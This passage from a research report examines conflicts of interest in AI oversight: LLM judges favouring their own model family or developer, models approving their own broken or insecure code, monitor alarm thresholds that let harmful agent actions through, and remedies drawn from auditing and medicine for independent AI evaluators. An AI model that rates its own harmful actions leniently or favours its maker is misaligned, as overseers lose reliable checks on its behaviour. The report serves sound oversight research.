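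| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

All four families benefited from having a relative as judge. Two human researchers, who did not know which model had written what, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and controlling for their verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as other text, and controlling for predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%. But Awuni and colleagues also found that the judges reversed their verdict more than half the time when the two answers swapped places, so the order of the answers could affect a single verdict more than which model wrote them.

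A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's answers, even if the two are from different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small Mistral model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on 30,000 from Google's Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two copies' outputs.

The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. This is then averaged over the two students. A student that wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model does has an average of 50%, so its score is 20%. The table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

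| Relationship | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The model that wrote the answers had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers, so preference leakage does not affect every pair. The scores show that the judges disagreed in their students' favour but not which judge was right, so Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 wrongly preferred models trained on its own answers about 18 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred their rivals.

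The judges did little better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a simple text classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded a familiar style without being able to reliably identify its source. A developer could create the same problem by using one model both to write an agent's training examples and to monitor the agent, though these experiments tested chat answers, not agents' actions.

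### Judging an action the model has just taken

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) stud
ied models that check their own actions. In the neutral version of the test, a user showed the model some code and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the code appeared as the model's own previous reply, or the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

In a test with code repairs, a model had a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen broken one when the code was presented neutrally. This fell to 92% when the code was the model's own previous reply and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Scores rose most for broken code, which is the worst pattern for an overseer. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was presented as their own work. All ten models showed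 the bias in at least some tests, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias was also much weaker when the code shown as the model's reply came from another model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten when told that Claude had written a transcript, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. The earlier Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

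Asking an agent to review its own work at the end of a task takes little extra compute, because the agent has already processed the whole conversation. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use this arrangement, in which Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. A separate monitor that reads the action in a fresh conversation largely avoids this bias, even if it is a copy of the agent.

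### Does a model go easier on its developer?

A model could judge its own text fairly and still protect the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty*, using 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They asked 21 of the companies' models about the stories, including whether each story was a reason to boycott the company or change its leadership. Judge models then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. The analysis adjusted for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable to all the companies.

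Models from four of the companies were more favourable to their own developer. The effect was largest for xAI, at about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, followed by DeepSeek (0.3), Anthropic (0.2) and OpenAI (0.1). Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. For each of the four companies that showed the effect, the newest model was its least partial. That could mean favouritism is declining, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

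The seven companies' models also served as the judges, and their scores did not noticeably depend on whether a story concerned their own developer. As judges, they followed a detailed scoring guide, whereas the original questions were open to opinion. A monitor with precise instructions may therefore be less partial than the same model in conversation, but the experiment did not test this by varying how precise the instructions were.

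*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between companies. When asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of the companies.

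Their grading experiment is closer to oversight. They gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A developer could avoid this bias by leaving the names out, though an agent's records might still reveal its maker.

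A model can favour a company without being trained to be loyal to it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had just been given. When told that they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes for the favouritism they found, but their results cannot distinguish between them. A developer may have intended it, training data may have included employees' flattering descriptions of their employer, or the model may have developed the goal on its own.

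None of these experiments involved a model monitoring an agent whose misconduct would embarrass the model's developer. They show that some models favour their makers, mostly by small amounts, but not that such a model would fail to report misconduct.

### How the developer's interests reach a monitor through people

An impartial monitor can still serve its developer's commercial interests, because the developer's staff choose its training examples and decide how to use it. If the product team considers it normal for an agent to disable a test that often fails for no good reason, staff may label such cases harmless, and the monitor will learn to let them through. Staff can do this in good faith, much as auditors can read ambiguous accounts in a client's favour without realising it.

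Staff also choose the alarm threshold. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones a day, and a monitor gives each a suspicion score. Harmless actions score 2 on average and harmful ones score 7, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Checking a flagged action takes a reviewer five minutes, and each reviewer works eight hours a day.

| Score that raises a flag | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
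|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 6,681 | 70 |
| 6 | 31 | 2,275 | 24 |
| 7 | 50 | 621 | 7 |
| 8 | 69 | 135 | 2 |

The monitor is equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in every row. Moving the threshold from 5 to 7 cuts both false alarms and reviewers by about 90%, but triples the number of harmful actions that get through.

The best threshold depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose each false alarm costs the developer $10 in staff time and lost work, and each missed action does $5,000 of damage. If all the damage is counted, a threshold of 5 is the cheapest of the four, at about $147,000 a day. But if customers and outsiders bear 90% of the damage, a missed action costs the developer only $500, and its own costs are lowest at a threshold of 7, at about $31,000 a day compared with $75,000 at 5. A developer that minimised its own costs would therefore choose 7 and miss 50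 harmful actions a day instead of 16, without anyone tampering with the monitor or lying about its results.

Staff who respond only to the problems they hear about will also keep raising the threshold, because they hear mostly about false alarms. A customer notices at once when an agent stops in the middle of a harmless task, and may switch to a competitor, but a harmful action that nobody flagged may never be discovered. If customers report one false alarm in ten and a fifth of the missed actions are eventually discovered, a threshold of 5 produces about 668 complaints a day and three discovered misses.

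A developer can also set the wrong threshold by accident. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples from other sources can make a model that monitors itself look better than it will be in use. In the constructed case, if the model scores its own harmful actions one point lower than the harmful examples in the test, then at a threshold of 5 it will miss 31 harmful actions a day instead of the expected 16. The number of false alarms will not change, so the developer will not be able to detect the problem from the daily workload.

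A low threshold also achieves little without enough people to read the flags. If the developer employs only seven reviewers and sets the threshold at 5, the reviewers will have about 30 seconds for each flag. They may also report to a manager who wants to release the agent on time, which would give them a reason to accept an innocent explanation when the evidence is unclear.

When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real fault, the flag is recorded as a false alarm, which makes the monitor appear too sensitive. The developer may then raise the threshold for flagging. If the developer also uses dismissed flags as training examples of harmless behaviour, the monitor will learn to overlook the same fault.

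## Which remedies have worked for human overseers?

Researchers have tested several of the rules that governments and employers introduced to address conflicts of interest among accountants, doctors and rating agencies. Some rules ban conflicts or require people to disclose them. Others have someone check the overseer's work, set the overseer's questions in advance, or stop the company from choosing its overseer. Disclosure is the most common remedy, but its results are among the least encouraging.

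### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure leaves the overseer's conflict of interest in place and relies on readers of the overseer's report to take it into account. It costs little, and nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes it, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain's doctoral thesis gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. Estimators earned more when their guesses were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others had a conflict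 of interest because they earned more when it was high. In one group with this conflict, estimators saw a note disclosing it in large bold type below the suggestion.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
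| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice rose by $4. Cain suggests that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected. Others may have felt "moral licensing", a sense that misleading people is fair once they have been warned.

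A hidden conflict did no harm by the measure in the last row because the students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. Cain therefore also compared the students' guesses with what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. The average error was then $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

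People find it hard to ignore a number even when they distrust its source. In another experiment in the thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer that way made no significant difference. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. Readers of an AI company's safety report might likewise learn more from a second assessment than from a statement about who paid for the first.

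Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is supposed to protect. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people could trust advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet feel more pressure to follow it because they felt obliged to help the adviser.

### When disclosure helps

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let some advisers refuse it. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who could see only a corner of the grid. When advisers had no choice about their pay, disclosure again made their advice less accurate. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

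In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between pay that rewarded an accurate answer and pay that rewarded a high one, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% chose the pay that rewarded a high answer, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose the conflict. On average, the advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it, and the share of people who ended up with the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% accepted it with disclosure.

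The improvement came from advisers who avoided the conflict. Those who accepted it did not give significantly better advice when they had to disclose it. An AI evaluator can turn down a consulting contract, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Disclosure may therefore discourage evaluators from taking side business but do little about their dependence on developers for access.

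Professional norms may matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase or decrease bias, depending on whether advisers thought their role was to put clients or themselves first. Studies disagree on whether disclosure and concern for reputation work well together. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned how good the advice had been. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that concern for reputation curbed biased advice only when the conflict was not disclosed.

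Outside the laboratory, disclosing a conflict of interest often has little effect on the people told about it. Rose, Sah and colleagues randomly varied whether patients' appointment reminders described their doctor's payments from industry (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). Among the 867 patients who attended and answered a survey, those who had received the disclosure knew more about the payments but trusted their doctors just as much. Patients who received the disclosure were also no more likely to cancel or miss an appointment.

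### Public registers of payments to doctors

A public register might still work by embarrassing doctors or companies into avoiding payments. Massachusetts passed a strict law on drug company gifts in 2009. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes a study by Chao and Larkin that compared over 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states, for two years before and after the law. The law reduced prescriptions of marketed brand-name drugs by about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, but prescribing did not change significantly among the doctors who took the most money.

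Disclosure may not account for all of the 4%, because the Massachusetts law also banned gifts and required companies to adopt a code of conduct with yearly compliance audits (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025, *From symbolism to substance*). The paper cites earlier research in which gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

Cheng and colleagues used the federal register, which began in 2013, to test whether earlier state laws had cut payments. If a state's law had worked, the register should have had less effect there. In Maryland, which had no earlier law, travel payments from four large drug companies fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts after 2013. The researchers conclude that the strict Massachusetts law had worked and that weaker laws in three other states had not.

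The evidence for that contrast is thin. The same calculation gives a larger gap, 51%, for Minnesota, one of the states with a weak law, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Each estimate compares just two states over four years. The choice of comparison state also matters. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024), by the same researchers, compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states and found no significant change in travel payments, but it did find that companies bought meals for fewer doctors in those neighbouring states once the federal register began.

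*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (2020) associates the federal register with more payments to orthopaedic surgeons but a lower median value. Research payments did not change relative to the comparison group. In 2021 the government extended the register to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the generic share of their prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than that of doctors, whom the register already covered. The researchers consider this too small to matter clinically. About 85% of these prescriptions were already for generics, which left limited room for improvement.

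The government estimated that complying with the federal register costs the industry $180 million a year. The register lets outsiders trace payments, including those from makers of AI medical devices, which is a clear benefit that these studies don't count. But none of the studies measured whether doctors became better at noticing faults in a product.

### Banning or limiting ties

Stopping a payment should work better than publicising it, and this seems to be true of drug marketing. When academic medical centres restricted visits by sales representatives, their doctors prescribed the marketed drugs less often and generics more often. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) found that the marketed drugs' share of prescriptions fell by about 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 19%.

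The results are less clear for auditors. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, so that they wouldn't go easy on a client to protect more profitable work. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess.

Researchers looked for this effect in the fees that companies paid before the ban. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on the choice of measures. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied over a thousand companies in financial distress and found no link between these fees and whether the auditor warned that the company might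 fail. This null result deserves some weight because an auditor's warnings are a more direct measure of oversight than signs of manipulated earnings. It doesn't rule out harm in extreme cases such as Enron.

Compulsory rotation limits the time an overseer has to become attached to a client, and it means a successor will soon read the old files. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the rotation of individual audit partners in China by looking at how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. This suggests that auditing improves both when a partner expects a successor to read the files and when the successor takes over.

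Changing the whole firm is more disruptive, because the new auditors must learn the business from scratch. In Italy, which has required this for listed companies since the 1970s, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. An AI company's internal systems may take even longer to learn, so rotating the lead evaluator might preserve more knowledge than replacing the organisation.

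Cooling-off periods are meant to stop overseers from favoring a company that might later hire them. American law bars an audit firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team has left to become one of the company's top financial officers. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found good evidence of this problem at rating agencies. Before they moved, analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings relative to those from other agencies, but they had not inflated their ratings of other companies.

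The rating study did not test a cooling-off period. A one-year delay makes a job offer less attractive but doesn't remove it. The delay also makes oversight a less attractive career, which would be a serious drawback in a field as small as AI evaluation.

### Checking the overseer's work

An overseer with a conflict of interest has less to gain from a false report if someone is likely to discover it. Back-checks were part of the successful package in Gujarat, though the experiment did not test them separately.

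In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms by examining samples of their work. Foreign auditors of US-listed companies are subject to inspection too, but some governments, including China's, long refused to admit the inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals to compare foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

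Countries that admit inspectors may also have stricter courts or more cautious companies, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Inspection is also expensive. The PCAOB's approved budget for 2025 was about $400 million, most of it from fees on public companies and broker-dealers.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI evaluators. A public or accredited body would examine some evaluations chosen at random, along with those that are especially important or have attracted credible complaints. Evaluators would have to repeat unsupported work at their own expense, and those with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments.

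Liability makes an overseer pay for carelessness after the event. American auditors face a greater risk of lawsuits over the accounts in a company's first public share offering than over its later annual accounts. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared audits of both kinds of accounts for the same companies and found that auditors allowed less optimism in the offering accounts and charged higher fees. Liability may have made the auditors stricter, but a company's finances also change when it goes public, which could also explain the difference.

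How well liability deters evaluators depends on their chance of losing in court. Suppose leniency would bring an evaluator $1 million in future business, and the evaluator expects a 5% chance that a court will hold it responsible. Damages would have to exceed $20 million to remove the financial temptation. A small nonprofit could not pay that and might stop testing dangerous models. The threat of lawsuits did not keep Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

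### Fixing the question in advance

Advance registration doesn't change the overseer's income, but it limits what the overseer can do with unwelcome results. Researchers who run a medical trial record its main outcome in a public register before they start. If the drug fails on that outcome, they can't quietly replace it with a different main outcome, and others can see that the trial exists even if nobody publishes the results.

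*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

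Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results could account for a drop of this size. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one, about half of the later trials could have looked successful.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other causes. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Growing industry influence should have made positive results more common, not less. Later trials more often counted events such as deaths and heart attacks instead of measuring something easier to change, such as blood pressure. But even among the trials on their list that counted such events, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

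Two explanations are harder to dismiss. At about the same time as registration, ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the funding institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study cannot show that registration caused the drop.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests the link to conflicts of interest more directly by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three others. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Because the drugs were the same, the difference can't come from companies testing only their better products.

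Most of the sponsor's advantage seems to come from unfavourable trials that nobody published. Adding unpublished trials to the data would remove about 90% of the advantage if there were three for every trial already included and they resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom could find. That estimate has a wide margin of error. The advantage shrank after leading medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005, though new reporting laws and changing habits may also have helped.

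*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) looked for signs of selective reporting in 4,810 drug trials. Suspiciously many main results just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in trials registered only after they had started, but not in trials registered in advance. The difference remained in comparisons of trials from the same sponsor, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register on time.

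Other research is less favourable to registration. Decker and Ottaviani cite one study that found journals' registration rules had no effect on publication bias, and another, of economics experiments, that found registration alone made no difference but a complete analysis plan did. A register also achieves less if nobody enforces reporting. Oostrom's data include results from only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

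Before starting work, an AI evaluator could similarly publish a list of tests, the exact model version and the results that would count as dangerous. This would make it harder for the company to have an embarrassing test left out. Evaluators would still need freedom to follow up unexpected behaviour, and they could report those findings separately from the planned tests.

### Giving someone else the choice and the bill

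An overseer has little reason to please a company that can neither hire nor pay it. Several existing arrangements remove one or both powers, though each makes the overseer depend on someone else. Most examples in the table come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy (the PCAOB) | Public authorities | Companies, through a fee set by rule | Politicians and officials who control the budget |
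| Review ordered by a regulator (UK Financial Conduct Authority) | The regulator or the company | The company under review | The regulator, if it makes the appointment |
| Random assignment (Gujarat) | A draw from a list of approved auditors | A central fund in the experiment; the plant, at a fixed fee, since the 2015 reform | Whoever decides which auditors join the list |
| Trust (Meta's Oversight Board) | The board and its trustees, with a role for Meta | Meta | The company's willingness to refill the trust |
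| Joint funding (Health Effects Institute) | Separate research and review committees | The US government and vehicle makers | Two funders with different interests |

A company that dislikes an evaluation would find it hard to withhold a levy. American drug companies have paid fees for the government's review of their products since 1992, and the regulator still decides whether to approve them. But the state is not always neutral. A government may prefer a reassuring report if it uses the models itself or wants its AI industry to beat foreign rivals. A regulator could also stop appointing evaluators who embarrass it.

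Random assignment prevents both the developer and the regulator from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, even if only four organisations are qualified. But the developer could be slow to provide access or staff to an evaluator it dislikes, so evaluators would also need a legal right of access.

A voluntary fund offers weaker protection. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time) into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Developers would no longer choose or pay their evaluators directly, but they could jointly reduce their contributions if they disliked the results. Meta's trust, which received $130 million for its first six years, has the same long-term weakness.

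No experiment has compared these arrangements. The Gujarat trial supports random assignment and central payment only as part of a package, and it provides no evidence that a levy or an approved list would work alone.

### Does strict independence exclude the people who know most?

The main objection to strict independence is that it removes expertise along with bias. The UCLA article mentions some evidence for this, from research in which news of a drug's side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties than among other doctors. The rating agencies also predicted defaults better once issuers paid them, so a tie may bring useful information.

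But drug companies' payments don't seem to work mainly by giving doctors useful information. Chao and Larkin found that the Massachusetts law affected new drugs less than older ones. If information were the main reason the payments worked, the law should have affected new drugs most, because doctors knew least about them.

The kind of financial tie an expert has may matter more than whether they have any. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 members of the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. People with broad industry experience can therefore judge a product fairly, at least when they don't depend on one company. The study recorded votes but could not show which were correct.

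Excluding an expert with a conflict of interest can make oversight worse. Suppose an expert who hopes for more work from a developer catches 80% of faults and reports 70% of those, or 56% of all faults. An outsider with no ties who catches 50% and reports 95% of those would report only 47.5%. If a central fund, rather than the developer, paid the expert, and a back-check raised the expert's reporting rate to 90%, the expert would report 72% of all faults.

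The objection is therefore stronger against rules that exclude people for their past experience than against rules on who pays them now. Even a developer's current employees can explain how a system works while someone else decides what to test and what to publish.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they improve oversight, from strongest to weakest.

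| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assignment and payment, with back-checks | Randomised experiment with repeated measurements | Tested only as a package, in one industry |
| Advance registration | Several large comparisons, including the same drugs under different sponsors | No random assignment, and some null results |
| Public inspection | Comparison of auditors open and closed to inspectors | Countries may differ in other ways |
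| Limits on gifts and sales visits | Comparisons of doctors before and after new rules | Measures prescribing, not missed faults |
| Disclosure of avoidable conflicts | Randomised laboratory experiments | Payment registers had small or uneven effects |
| Rotation and bans on other services | Studies of company audits | Mixed results |
| Cooling-off periods, liability, and levies or funds without back-checks | Mostly evidence of the problem, or arguments about design | Little direct testing of the remedy |
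| Disclosure of unavoidable conflicts | Randomised laboratory experiments | Advice often became more biased |

A remedy can rank low either because it failed or because nobody has tested it well. Cooling-off periods, for example, may work but have not been well tested, whereas disclosing a conflict that the overseer cannot avoid has done harm in several experiments. Those results are a reason not to treat disclosure as a solution, but they do not justify keeping conflicts secret, since researchers need to know about a tie before they can measure its effects.

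## How independent do current rules make AI evaluators?

Few binding rules govern the independence of AI evaluators. As of December 2026, a frontier AI company can usually choose its evaluator, decide what the evaluator may see and ask for redactions in the report. The main voluntary standard relies heavily on disclosing conflicts of interest, which does little about those an evaluator cannot avoid. The European Commission can appoint evaluators itself and fine a company that refuses them access, but only in limited circumstances.

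### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum has a general standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), and separate conditions for embedded evaluators. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 fills in a checklist about how it did its work and publishes the answers with its findings. METR did so for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and the nonprofit research lab Transluce plans to rely on AEF-1 when it reports on its work at OpenAI.

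Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Most lesser ties don't disqualify an evaluator but must be disclosed. For example, the evaluator has to say whether a competitor owns part of it and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

Some evaluators set themselves stricter rules. METR refuses all funding from AI companies, which goes further than a ban on financial control, but its policy still allows it to use their models for free. An evaluator that writes its own policy can change it, and usually decides for itself whether it has complied.

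After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's funding in November 2026, people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then looked for conflicts of interest that the standard's checklist would miss and found several.

The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. Scientific journals usually consider past ties too. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

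These examples show a gap in disclosure, but they don't show that either researcher was biased. Someone who has recently left a company may feel loyal to it or may have left in frustration. A four-year disclosure rule would let readers take this into account without excluding anyone.

Job talks are a more serious conflict, because the evaluator has something to gain while the work is under way. Bak-Coleman's example comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR volunteered a fact the employment question would not have revealed. The assessment was also unflattering. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself.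 A team without the conflict might have been harsher, but the case is poor evidence that job talks produce favourable reports.

This conflict is also easy to remove. A team member can step aside, or postpone the job talks until the report is out, and the evaluator keeps its access to the company. A rule requiring this would be much less restrictive than one excluding everyone who had ever worked for an AI company.

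AEF-1 bars only the provider of a system from controlling its evaluator, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed the competitor's stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule, researchers at Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, could still examine OpenAI's models, but someone else would have to approve any verdict about OpenAI's safety.

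Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, and gives a hypothetical example. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

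The standard has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, and an honest evaluator would surely mention a sister and a father. But this relies on the evaluator to recognise which ties matter, and the experiments with auditors suggest that people are bad at judging how much a role has affected them. A specific question is therefore more likely to bring out a tie that the evaluator considers harmless.

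Two of Bak-Coleman's criticisms are less convincing. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and notes that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its writers' own work. AEF-1 covers operating conditions in general, so it can reasonably be longer than a policy on conflicts alone. The self-citation may explain why its writers overlooked rules that are routine in medicine, but it doesn't affect whether the standard works.

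The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist. More questions would not resolve Bak-Coleman's objection that an evaluator may judge a company leniently to secure future access, because every evaluator that needs the company's permission has this conflict and would give the same answers. Removing the conflict would require a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

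### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. Under this agreement, which is not a statute, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

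The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore both keep the commitment, one by hiring a demanding evaluator with full access and the other by paying for a narrow review from a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would probably gain business from such rules, but the accord does have this gap.

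### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. It announced the first four on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table, based on Mowshowitz and the evaluators' own announcements, shows what each evaluator is to do.

| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
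| Goodfire | Training runs, studied by analysing what happens inside the model | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a preliminary agreement covers a separate test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; public results on released models only |

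Transluce's terms are the most fully described. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also see selected internal tests and many transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

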